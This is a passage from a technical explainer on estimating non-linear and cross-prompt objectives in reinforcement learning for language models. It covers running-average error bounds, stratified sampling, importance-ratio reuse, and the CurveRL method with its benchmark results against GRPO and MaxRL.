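With β = 0.01, the estimate would still show a gap of almost 0.1 when the true gap reached zero, so training would overshoot. Wang and colleagues bound the expected squared error of u after each step:

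```
new error ≤ (1 − β) · old error + (C/β) · (last change in θ)² + 2Vβ²
```

The first term is what remains of the old error, the second is the lag caused by moving the parameters, and the third is noise from the new batch. C bounds how fast the averages can change with θ, and V bounds the variance of ĝ.

For the method to converge, α and β must both shrink over time, and their values at successive steps must satisfy

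```
Σ α = ∞,   Σ β = ∞,   Σ ( α² + β² + α²/β ) < ∞
```

For example, α = k^(−0.9) and β = k^(−0.6) at step k meet these conditions. The learning rate must shrink faster than β so that the running estimate can catch up with the model. The theorem also requires the gradient of f to change gradually, which rules out the absolute gap.

If the whole objective is convex in θ, the parameters converge to an optimum. With the best step sizes in the analysis, the error of the averaged parameters after k steps falls as k^(−1/4), compared with k^(−1/2) for ordinary stochastic gradients on a linear problem. Halving the error takes 16 times as many steps instead of four times.

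Language-model problems aren't convex, so the theorem guarantees only that any limit point has zero gradient. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, prove that stochastic gradients can still reach a global optimum if an invertible change of variables makes the problem convex. But many settings of a large network's parameters give the same policy, so the map from parameters to policies isn't invertible. Their result also assumes unbiased gradients, which a lagging estimate doesn't provide.

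Some objectives need many running averages at once, for example one per prompt. *Solving Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization via Multi-block-Single-probe Estimator* (2026) handles this case and limits the error by recomputing every average exactly at regular intervals. Between recomputations, it adds the change in each sampled value since the last exact computation. This works for a finite dataset, but a language model's average reward cannot be computed exactly, so a developer would have to substitute a large evaluation run.

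### Rare groups

If 5% of prompts come from group B, a random batch of 64 prompts contains fewer than two of them 16% of the time. The squared gap then can't be estimated without bias. *Stratified sampling* fixes the number of prompts from each group in advance. With 32 prompts from each group, one response per prompt and a reward variance of 0.24, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is 0.12. Random sampling would need about 340 prompts to match this.

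The group means need no correction, because each uses only its own group's prompts. But any term defined over the whole population, such as average reward or a KL penalty, needs reweighting. In this example, responses from group B need a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and those from group A a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Without these weights, the developer would train for the unweighted average of the two group means.

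Stratification requires knowing the group before sampling. It can't guarantee enough responses in a confidence bin or in the worst 5% of rewards, because membership depends on what the model generates.

### Reusing old responses

When responses were sampled from an older policy, correcting a linear objective takes one probability ratio per response. Correcting an objective defined on k responses, such as max@k, takes a product of k ratios.

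Products of ratios quickly become too noisy to use. If each ratio has mean 1 and variance v, the old sets are worth roughly 1/(1 + v)^k as many fresh ones:

| Variance of one ratio | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 96% | 73% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 17% | 0.08% |

A batch that is still useful for average reward may therefore be almost worthless for pass@32.

Cross-prompt statistics are often averages, and each response in an average needs only its own importance ratio. This makes it feasible to correct an old group mean, but the current model has to recompute the probability of every old response. A running average avoids this computation but lags behind the current model.

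### CurveRL: a window of past success rates

CurveRL, which weights prompts by the rank of their success rates, is a complete system that carries a cross-prompt statistic from one step to the next. Sun and colleagues use 256 prompts per step with eight responses each, and keep the success rates from the last 10 steps. Each step works as follows:

1. From the window, estimate the share F(p) of recent prompts with a success rate of p or lower, and the density f(p) of prompts near p.
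2. Sample eight responses to each new prompt and compute its observed success rate p̂.
3. Skip the prompt if all eight responses are right or all are wrong.
4. Otherwise, give each response an advantage of (r − p̂) · f(p̂)/F(p̂), and add p̂ to the window.
5. Update the model once, and remove the oldest step from the window.

Dividing by F gives more weight to prompts that rank low, and multiplying by f gives more weight to success rates that many prompts share. Suppose success rates of 1/8 through 7/8 make up 40, 20, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4% of the window early in training, and 5, 8, 12, 15, 18, 20 and 22% later. The table compares the resulting weights with those of GRPO and MaxRL, scaled so that a prompt with one success in eight has a weight of 1.

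| Success rate | GRPO | MaxRL | CurveRL, early | CurveRL, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/8 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4/8 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 7/8 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

In this example, CurveRL concentrates on hard prompts more than MaxRL does while most prompts are hard, and less once most are easy.

The window has to lag behind the model. If F described the current success rates exactly, the ranks would always be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the objective, the average of log F(p), would be −1 for every policy and could not be improved. CurveRL therefore treats F as fixed during each update. For that update the objective is within-prompt, and the other prompts affect it only through the window. The objective changes as the window does, so the convergence results for running averages, which assume a fixed f, don't cover it.

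The experiments used two Qwen3 models, trained for 1,000 steps on about 53,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. Each batch was used for only one update, so probability ratios were unnecessary. The table shows results averaged over all eight benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 35.6 | 16.3 | 42.0 |
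| GRPO | 16.2 | 34.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 38.6 | 26.7 | 51.0 |
| CurveRL | 17.2 | 40.7 | 26.0 | 54.4 |

CurveRL had the highest pass@64 for both models. Sun and colleagues also report a higher average pass@1 for CurveRL than for MaxRL, but only over the five benchmarks in their main table. On the other three, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.9% with CurveRL and 27.1% with MaxRL, which puts MaxRL ahead overall.

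The length of the window matters about as much as the choice of method. On five benchmarks with the smaller model, CurveRL's average pass@64 was 42.3% with a window of one step, 44.5% with ten and 42.5% with fifty. MaxRL averaged 41.8% on the same benchmarks, so CurveRL loses most of its lead if the window is too short or too long. This fits the tradeoff between noise and lag.

### Requirements by class

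The table splits the two non-linear classes according to the kind of statistic they need.

| Class | Sampling unit | Shared statistic | Estimator | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One response | None | Reward minus an independent baseline | Giving prompts with more responses more weight |
| Within-prompt, defined on k responses | One prompt with at least k responses | Rewards of the rollout group | Average over sets of k | Splitting the group, or centring, which can train for k − 1 |
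| Within-prompt, other functions | One prompt with a large group | Success rate or quantile at that prompt | Plug-in estimate or truncated series | Bias in small groups |
| Cross-prompt, based on averages | A batch with several prompts from every group | Group means or pooled shares | Split batch, leave-one-out or running average | Averaging penalties over sub-batches |
| Cross-prompt, based on ranks or thresholds | A large pool of prompts | Order of all responses, or a quantile | Pooled ranks or a window of past steps | Too few prompts, or an outdated window |
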